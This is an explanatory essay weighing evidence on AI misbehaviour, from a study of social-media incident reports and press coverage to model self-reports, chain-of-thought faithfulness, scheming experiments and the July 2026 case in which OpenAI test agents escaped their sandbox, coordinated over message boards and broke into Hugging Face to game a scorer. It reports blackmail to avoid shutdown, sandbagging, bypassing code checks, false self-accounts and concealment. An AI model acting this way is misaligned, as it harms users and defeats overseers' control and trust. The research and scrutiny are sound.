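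Most of the total therefore only just qualified. The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", but a post could qualify by showing misalignment or concealment alone, without scheming. They also define misalignment loosely enough to include a single action that departs from what the user asked for, whether or not the model knew it was doing anything wrong. However, they instructed Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

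To test the scoring, two expert reviewers marked 52 posts, and the researchers compared the results with those of nine language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with no sign of scheming. In the full collection, genuine cases were rare. If Claude wrongly passed one in every 500 screened posts, more than 360 of the 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could not detect such a rare error. The reviewers also saw the same images as Claude, so they had no independent way to spot a forged screenshot.

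Some duplicates also seem to have survived. The researchers re-examined a group of five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, and counted them as five incidents. But according to their summaries, one post was a later report of a database deletion already in the group, another was a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third was a round-up covering several companies' agents, so the group seems to contain only two incidents. The database deletion also appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. Three extra incidents hardly change the total, but this group received a closer check, and groups of two posts received none. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for "manual review".

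### What the 4.9-fold rise means

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000, so more talk about scheming cannot easily explain the whole increase.

The typical agent may not have become more likely to misbehave. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, came out in November 2025, and the major developers released several more capable models over the next few months. If five times as many people were using agents, reports could rise fivefold even if agents behaved the same way. Users may also have begun posting clearer screenshots, which would push more posts over the threshold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They would need the total number of interactions to calculate a rate, and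 only the developers have that number.

They also acknowledge that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, and that the worst cases were hard to attribute to scheming. In one, Claude Code deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work, but it may simply have failed to foresee what its command would do.

The researchers compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The comparison seems about right, because a cluster of Yellow Cards gives a regulator good reason to investigate a medicine but does not establish that it made anyone ill.

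Further checking can add a lot to an incident report, as the highest-scoring incident shows. An agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. If those instructions are complete, it is much less likely that the owner had set the agent up to attack people.

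### Can a shared chat link mislead?

The study accepted both screenshots and public links to chats. Anyone can alter a screenshot, but the researchers write that the links "cannot be doctored or faked". A link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's own website, where the user cannot rewrite the model's words. This protects well against forged text, but a genuine link can still leave out a great deal.

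Many chatbots let users write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and a shared link may not display them. A user could instruct the chatbot to play a machine plotting its escape whenever anyone asks about its plans. The link would then show a real exchange in which an innocent question gets a sinister answer, without the instruction that caused it. A user can also edit a question and try again until the chatbot produces something alarming, then share only the last version. The link may also omit uploaded files, or details the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations. It cannot be used to confirm events outside the chat, so if an agent writes that it has deleted a folder, someone still has to check whether the folder is gone.

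Claude's scoring instructions excluded behaviour that a user had deliberately engineered, but Claude could apply that rule only to what it could see. The McMartin videotapes had a similar gap, since they left out the questions that parents had already asked at home.

### How the press retold the study

The Centre published its findings on 27 March 2026, and reporters soon got some of them wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", a tenth of the real figure. It also called Shambaugh the agent's "human controller", although he had no control over it and had only rejected its code. This second error makes the incident sound much more like a rebellion, because it implies that the agent attacked its own operator. The magazine may have copied the error from an earlier article.

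The news site Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The researchers had measured a rise in reported incidents, most of which were not clearly scheming. The article did keep their description of the deceptions as largely "low-stakes". TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) called the incidents "AI misuse", a term that normally means people using AI for bad purposes, which the researchers had tried to exclude. Fortune (2026) reported that the Centre had found such behaviour to be "widespread", but a search for alarming posts cannot show how common the behaviour is in conversations that nobody posted.

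These look like ordinary mistakes made in a hurry, and not all of them exaggerated the findings. The error over transcripts made the study look smaller. But a reader who compared the articles would have found that they broadly agreed that AI systems were scheming far more often, because they all described the same study.

The OECD's monitor combined 15 items dated 27 and 28 March into a single entry. Seven were in Greek. Others came from Democratic Underground, a political discussion site, and End Time Headlines, which covers the news in light of biblical prophecy. The monitor classed the entry as an incident on the grounds that the harms were "realized rather than merely potential".

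That label is defensible because some users had lost data, but the AI-generated explanation for it was much weaker. It cited risks to critical infrastructure and military applications as though they met the test for harm that had already occurred, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues had mentioned military systems only as a possible future danger. The entry also recorded a study of 698 separate events as one incident, so counting entries would give a very different total from counting events.

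The monitor's software also classified each of the 15 items. It labelled 14 of them incidents, but labelled an article from The Cool Down a hazard because "no direct harm has been reported". All 15 items described the same study. The software classified each writer's description of it and apparently did not check the paper to settle the disagreement. The OECD warns users not to report the monitor's information as its official view, but people who see the monitor's numbers in someone else's chart may not see that warning.

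### The drone that "killed" its operator

Even an expert's report can describe something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the society's published summary, he appeared to describe a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes ordered it to hold back. According to the summary, the drone "killed" the operator for getting in the way. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to send the orders.

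News outlets around the world repeated the story, and some headlines left out that the death had supposedly occurred in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

Reporters had a better source than most viral stories have, since Hamilton was senior, named and in charge of relevant work. His position made the story believable, but reporters still needed a record of the test. They would probably have found the problem before publication if they had asked when the simulation took place and who had the results.

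The correction came within days because the Air Force could check its own work and Hamilton was willing to explain himself. During the Satanic panic, nobody could issue a similar denial on behalf of an alleged secret cult.

The drone story was a thought experiment, not evidence of what models can do, but it may still have been a useful warning. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, against explicit instructions. Those tests are evidence of what models can do under particular conditions. According to Fortune, Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen this behaviour in Claude's actual use.

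### The Los Angeles Times column and its critic

In early September 2026 the Los Angeles Times published a column by Anita Chabria headlined "What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us". The flyingpenguin blog post *LA Times Reports AI as Today's Satanic Panic* argued in reply that the column repeated the pattern of the McMartin coverage. Chabria had quoted three experts who were already alarmed about AI, cited no primary document, and treated the experts' agreement as corroboration.

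The blogger's complaint about sourcing is fair, because experts who read the same reports and attend the same meetings may agree without checking anything independently, as the speakers on the satanism seminar circuit did. But the blogger also dismissed the experts because one had graduated recently and another had written a book, which has no bearing on whether they were right.

Some of the blogger's corrections are more accurate than others. Chabria wrote that over 1,000 "industry leaders" had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,300 signatories by the end of July. Dignum, in *Thinking in Public*, describes them as employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to manage the pace of AI development. The blogger was right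 that the letter did not demand an immediate slowdown, and "leaders" overstated the seniority of most signatories.

But the blogger went too far in writing that the signatories "say they want no pause". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) followed on 12 September, within a week or so of the column. Chabria misdescribed the letter but was closer to the truth about the industry's mood.

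The most serious dispute is about Chabria's claim that a model had been using a "secret message board" left behind by earlier AI products "that knew they were doomed". The blogger said she had merged two reports. The first, published on 26 August by the research groups METR and Redwood, covered about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. The second, published on 4 September, covered 18,000 posts that agents, most likely from OpenAI, had made on a German programmers' wiki. The blogger thought the message board came from the August report and accused Chabria of presenting old news as new.

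That accusation is doubtful. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using the German wiki as a message board, so Chabria may well have meant the September report, which was only days old. She could still have mixed in details from the other report.

The blogger also wrote that neither report described doomed models leaving knowledge to their successors, and that Chabria had "invented it". She may instead have exaggerated what Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in the same column, had told her. He spoke of agents maintaining projects "across generations" and sometimes accepting risks to individual agents for a larger objective. Even that wording goes beyond what messages alone can establish, because a message left for a later agent does not show that the first agent understood it was about to end.

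The comparison with McMartin fits the column's sourcing better than the events behind it. Investigators searched for years without finding victims of the supposed satanic cults, whereas the companies involved have confirmed the Hugging Face incident, which Chabria also covered. Her readers could reasonably believe that agents had broken into another company's systems, but they had much less reason to believe the column's claims about the agents' motives.

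## Can a model's own account of its behaviour be trusted?

The simplest way to find out why an AI model did something is to ask it. Models almost always answer, often fluently and with an apology, and news outlets have quoted such answers as confessions. In a few cases, the answer can be compared with other evidence.

### What the Replit agent got wrong

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked for an explanation and posted the replies. The agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, violated explicit instructions and panicked when database queries came back empty (Fortune, 2025).

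Some of this was true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. But the agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that the restore function worked when he tried it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

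The claim about panic is much harder to check. Language models learn from many texts in which people blame their mistakes on panic, so the agent could have made that claim whatever had happened inside it. After the incident, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from development ones, which suggests that the agent had been able to reach live data while working on an unfinished product. That access would explain how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent issued the command.

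Lemkin's questions were also leading. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, writes that Lemkin berated the agent and asked it for a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. Both requests assumed that the agent was guilty. It was, but an agent that had done nothing wrong might well have apologised too.

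Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has made false denials as well as doubtful confessions. In July 2025 it told users that a screenshot of one of its posts was fake, although Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) had a screen recording of the original. Early in 2026 news outlets reported that Grok had "admitted" lapses that let users create sexualised images of women, and that it was fixing them. Reporters had treated the chatbot as a spokesman for xAI, but Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) found no evidence that the company had acknowledged any failure, and Grok was still producing the images five days later.

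### Questioning a model and questioning a child

A model resembles a suggestible witness. Developers train models partly on what users like, which encourages them to agree with whatever answer a prompt implies. Models also play roles readily, so a question that reads like a scene from a thriller may get a reply in the same style.

A small change in the wording of a question can reverse a model's answer about its own behaviour. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues gave the language model Kimi K2 Thinking up to 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The program's code revealed which file held the number, and the model cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of runs. The researchers then asked the model whether its solution had been legitimate, and it answered yes about 80% of the time. It never answered yes when they asked about the same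 behaviour in the third person.

A model can also give its real reasons but misrepresent their relative importance. In another test, researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning for investors in 65% of runs. When required to justify its edits, it cited investor protection every time, legal compliance in 97% of cases and ethics in 84%. The researchers then changed the files to remove one concern at a time. Removing the ethical concern cut the share of runs with a warning to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change, although the model had cited ethics less often than the other two reasons.

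When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which matched the experiment's results. Its self-reports were therefore somewhat informative, but nobody could have known which version to believe without running the experiment.

Other research also suggests that self-reports carry some information. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after further training had made them harmful across many subjects, and as less harmful after retraining had corrected them. But denials can be worthless. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to admit these when asked. Because the models were deliberately trained this way, the study does not show how often ordinary models deny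 things falsely.

A child who was at the nursery may remember what happened there, but a model may have no memory of the act it is explaining. If the user asks in the same session, the model can reread the transcript but not the computation that produced each command. In a new session it may not have even the transcript, and its explanation may then be closer to a reader's guess than to a recollection.

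On the other hand, nobody can undo the effect of a leading question on a child, but an investigator with a saved transcript can rerun a model from the point before the first question. The investigator can then ask that question differently hundreds of times, each time to a copy that hasn't received the earlier questions.

Reruns also have limits, because a model's output is partly random and any websites the agent used may have changed since. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier work that identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. A rerun is therefore better evidence of what a model tends to do than of why it acted as it did in a particular incident.

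### Does the chain of thought give the real reason?

A chain of thought looks like better evidence than an answer to a later question, because the model writes it before acting. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by giving a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as one hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that models' reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

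Few real users plant hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches on more natural prompts as well. The researchers compared models' answers to pairs of related questions. If a model says that one building is taller than another, then says the opposite when the question is reversed, at least one of its explanations must be wrong, however sensible it looks. Models that write long reasoning before they answer were generally more faithful, but not completely.

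*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent planning a twenty-step break-in would probably have to write down some of the plan, while a single delete command needs little planning. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a comparison in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

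*Position* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to change the factor that was decisive according to the chain of thought and see whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implied. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did something similar with DeepSeek R1. R1 found a note in which a supposed earlier copy of itself described tampering with a test to keep AI out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, often after reasoning that it should be consistent with its earlier self. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, so in this case the chain of thought had pointed to a real cause.

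### The lesson from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned sign language, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers were thrilled. Another researcher, Herbert Terrace, later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. The Wee Care interviewers had prompted children's accusations in much the same way.

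Summerfield and colleagues begin by criticising the use of anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to block bots, and lied that it was blind. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

The critics also object to missing or weak control conditions. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The critics accept this as hacking, but the researchers' definition also covered unexpected moves, which could just be bad ones.

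The critics' third complaint is that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two orders. The critics point out that a model might waver in the same way between two desserts, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues criticise language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. Deception, for example, requires a model to mislead somebody while privately representing the truth, and many experiments do not establish that the model represents the truth. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

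### The experimenters' reply

Researchers who run these tests can answer that one striking example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and some say their results show no more than that. This defence is fair for such a limited claim, but a regulator cannot tell from one example how often the behaviour will occur. Summerfield and colleagues compare relying on one example to using one bad line call to judge whether a tennis player cheats.

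*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is a later, fuller reply to *Lessons from a Chimp* from the same institute. Järviniemi had co-written one of the studies that *Lessons from a Chimp* criticised. The team tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, over more than 600,000 runs, and measured how often the models broke rules or acted against people's intentions. They varied 12 features of the settings independently. Six of these, such as whether humans were monitoring the model, were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

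UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that strategic features accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour. Implying that the humans' aims differed from the model's multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5. The institute concludes that earlier one-off examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations, not just accidents.

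This answers the complaint about missing controls well, but the complaint about theory less well. The institute acknowledges that a different choice of features might have given a different split, and that it has less evidence about why each change had its effect. For example, a conflict of goals might give a model a reason to delete a message, or might only draw its attention to the option.

### Model forensics

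Other researchers start with one worrying act and try to find its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this "model forensics". Its main purpose is to tell misalignment from a mistake. In the accompanying paper, *Model Incrimination*, investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test each one by changing the prompt or setting, ideally one feature at a time, and rerunning the model. They can never check the true motive directly, so they rely on agreement between several independent experiments.

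In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to save a small change to some software, but an automatic check blocked the change because the existing code was full of errors. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then tested for concealment by letting it choose how widely someone would review its work. It did not choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial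 evidence of misalignment. They warned that it might have recognised the test or found the choice confusing.

### The blackmail test and other second looks

The best-known tests to receive this kind of scrutiny involve blackmail. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a model working for a fictional company could use an employee's affair to prevent its own shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, most of the models tested were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that version "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025).

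Summerfield and colleagues complained that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a more specific problem that Hopman and colleagues found. The prompt instructed the model to analyse its situation and what that meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed this instruction, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

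The post also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. A journalist who quoted the most chilling line of the transcript might therefore have quoted one that had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail.

Neither result fully clears the model. A rate of 18% would still be alarming in an office assistant, and the instruction may have brought out a tendency that something else could also trigger. Role-play doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. One might expect the opposite if it had been playing along with a fictional test, though this argument holds only if the chain of thought is accurate.

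*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases, including the blackmail test, where a closer look suggested a less sinister explanation. Four of the others are below.

| What the model did | What it might have meant | What a closer look suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Several models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems | Self-preservation | They had conflicting instructions, and stopped when told that shutdown took priority |
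| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted false attacks on Anthropic in the real ones | Deception | It interpreted the planted text as an attempt to hijack it, which training had taught it to ignore |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke an order to use only one tool after that tool was corrupted | Deliberate deception | It stopped when told what to do if the tool failed |
| Claude Mythos Preview finished tasks by overly aggressive methods that users would not endorse | Disregard for the user | Its drive to complete the user's goal outweighed the risks |

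The post's cases were chosen to make a point, so they cannot show what share of alarming incidents are innocent. Most of them also come from tests, not ordinary use.

Explaining too much away is also a danger. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a maths test that included a document stating that the model would not be deployed, and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic, if it scored above 50%. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the developers wanted a low score, and changes meant to clear up the confusion cut the rate to 4.2%. The same changes cut o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, but the researchers were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought.

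A researcher who had tested o3 more extensively objected that it had underperformed under many different wordings when its deployment or knowledge was threatened, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. Confusion about one prompt could not easily explain that pattern. The researcher added that someone can nearly always find changes that make bad behaviour disappear. Singh and Kroiz's team replied that their changes had targeted only the confusion and had not told o3 to do well, but accepted that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly. Their case for R1 remains considerably stronger than the one for o3.

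### Why an innocent motive is not enough

A mistaken model can do as much damage as a misaligned one. Lemkin lost his database whether the agent had misread a query or knowingly ignored him. It also seems generous to call a model "benign" if it takes reckless risks to finish a job, even if it is trying to help.

The motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, its developer might need only a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would probably find a way round the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures. Some precautions make sense in either case. Replit, for example, could separate its databases without finding out whether the agent had panicked.

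The post also raises a concern about reports of misalignment that are true. A capable misaligned model would probably act when it had a plausible excuse, so the evidence might look weak at first. Investigators would have to persuade people who remembered earlier stories that had turned out to be exaggerated. Goodman and colleagues had the same concern about real victims of child abuse.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which followed the blackmail tests, describes agents that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures. The finding that one sentence in a prompt accounted for most of the blackmail came from a different test, so it gives very little reason to dismiss these newer cases.

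## What can logs prove about an AI incident, and what can they not?

At its best, a log establishes what happened, in what order and from which account. Unlike a model's description of its own behaviour, it does not vary with the wording of a question. How well it establishes these facts depends on how people configured and maintained it.

Investigators need accurate timestamps to establish the order of events. When they compare two companies' records, they must also convert the times to one standard, usually UTC, or an effect may seem to come before its cause. Establishing who acted is harder, because a log usually records an account or a network address, not who was using it. If an AI agent signs in with a customer's stolen password, the log will show the customer's name.

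Logs are weaker evidence that something did not happen. A company's report that it found no sign of anyone copying its files means little if its systems do not record copying, or if it deletes its logs every month and the break-in happened several months earlier. Companies have fair reasons to delete logs, including cost and users' privacy, so somebody has to decide in advance which ones to keep and for how long.

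An agent that gains an administrator's powers may be able to alter a log, so the safest copy is on a system the agent cannot reach. Anyone who relies on that copy also needs a record of how it got from the original system to them, which courts call the chain of custody. Investigators can record a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. If the hash still matches later, nobody has changed the file since, though it may have been wrong to begin with.

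Even a perfect log of an agent's actions may not reveal the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. If an agent emails a private file to a stranger, the mail server's log could look the same in all three cases. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers, and companies that deploy agents, to keep much more than server logs, including records of the agent's activity (such as prompts and chains of thought), documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Investigators could then ask for this material, which public reports often leave out because it is sensitive.

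### What Hugging Face could see

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. Many of them contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers each had different records of what happened, so the incident is a good test of what records can establish.

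Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system and mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face already knew that the intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal clusters of machines.

But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or one that anyone could download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The attack came from another AI company's safety tests, and nothing in the 17,000 events showed that.

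Many of these records came from the attacking agents themselves. According to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted by the security specialist Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had taken over a server elsewhere and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that server while fighting off the attack. An intruder's records would be doubtful evidence alone, but the company compared them with logs from its own systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions, though the true number may be higher because it could count only what it had recovered.

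The company's staff first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

Hugging Face was more tentative about motive. "As far as we were able to infer", it wrote, the agents had been trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. It was right about the cheating, but the researchers who later read the agents' chains of thought gave a different reason for the attack.

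### How two investigations became one

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym. The next day, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled.

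Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of those credentials because the intruder in its own systems had taken them. It had also found the address of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the story is how OpenAI found out. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

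The two companies' records corroborate each other unusually well. Each company had collected its records for its own reasons, before either knew of a connection, and the records shared details that neither had published. In the ritual abuse cases, strangers' stories also matched, but books and television had already spread the details.

OpenAI's logs contained earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff linked it to agents using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and found that someone or something had gained administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI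 cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at the time. That may well be true, but some of their staff had identified it a week before the outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's logs were good enough to catch the problem in June, but the company had no rule for who had to be told and who could stop a test.

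Preserving the storage was right, because rebuilding the system without a copy could have destroyed evidence of what the agents had done in June. In Jordan, an officer left James Rud's trailer without the video cassettes and never got another chance to collect them.

Records of the agents' actions could not show what OpenAI had planned to do with one of the models involved, so outsiders have to rely largely on the company's word. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it described as pre-release. In August OpenAI called the second model an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The two descriptions are compatible, but readers could easily take "pre-release" to mean that the model was due for release.

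### Did the attack last a weekend or five days?

Published accounts gave several different lengths for the attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the link blogger skybrian, quotes the company's count of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", but the next passage it quotes covers four and a half days. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

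| Published time | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Over a weekend" (11–12 July) | Hugging Face, first notice | The agents' spread through its internal systems |
| About two and a half days | Hugging Face, quoted by skybrian | The time inside its systems, from early on 11 July |
| 9 July, 02:28 to 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier | Every action it recovered, including preparation on the outside server |
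| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI | From the agents' first access to the internet after the rebuild until the end of the break-in |

The second row starts at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when, according to OpenAI's table of events, a Hugging Face server first leaked confidential information. The last action Hugging Face recovered came about two days and ten hours later. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, about six hours before OpenAI says the agents first ran code on the outside server, at 08:30. The earliest actions may have been submissions to that server that ran no code, since Hugging Face counted submissions as well as commands.

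The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* confused these periods. It described agents that roamed the internet for more than four days before the incident, then spent two and a half days in the company's systems before carrying out 17,600 hacking actions. The shorter period was part of the longer one, and the 17,600 actions were spread across the whole longer period. The article also described two models as two agents. A reader would have thought that two agents hid in the company's systems for days before acting.

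InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) similarly misreported the number of agents that had found a way to communicate as 700. The actual number was about 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Those two numbers come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, which Hugging Face had never seen.

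A count of the board's activity between 8 and 13 July found more than 70,000 messages and files. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

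According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The transcripts suggest that they were not mainly after the answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it and fail them for cheating.

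Hugging Face's logs fit both explanations. The only customer content the agents accessed there was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, and an agent might want those for the answers or for clues about the marking. The researchers' explanation, that the agents wanted clues about the marking, is more convincing. It comes from the chains of thought, which can be misleading, but it also makes sense because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, since OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, and nobody could have learned that from Hugging Face's records.

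The researchers also learned part of why the agents cheated. Those that looked for another way to pass usually had impossible tasks. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym, roughly 30–40% by its designers' estimate, cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's figures also suggest a link between difficulty and cheating. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

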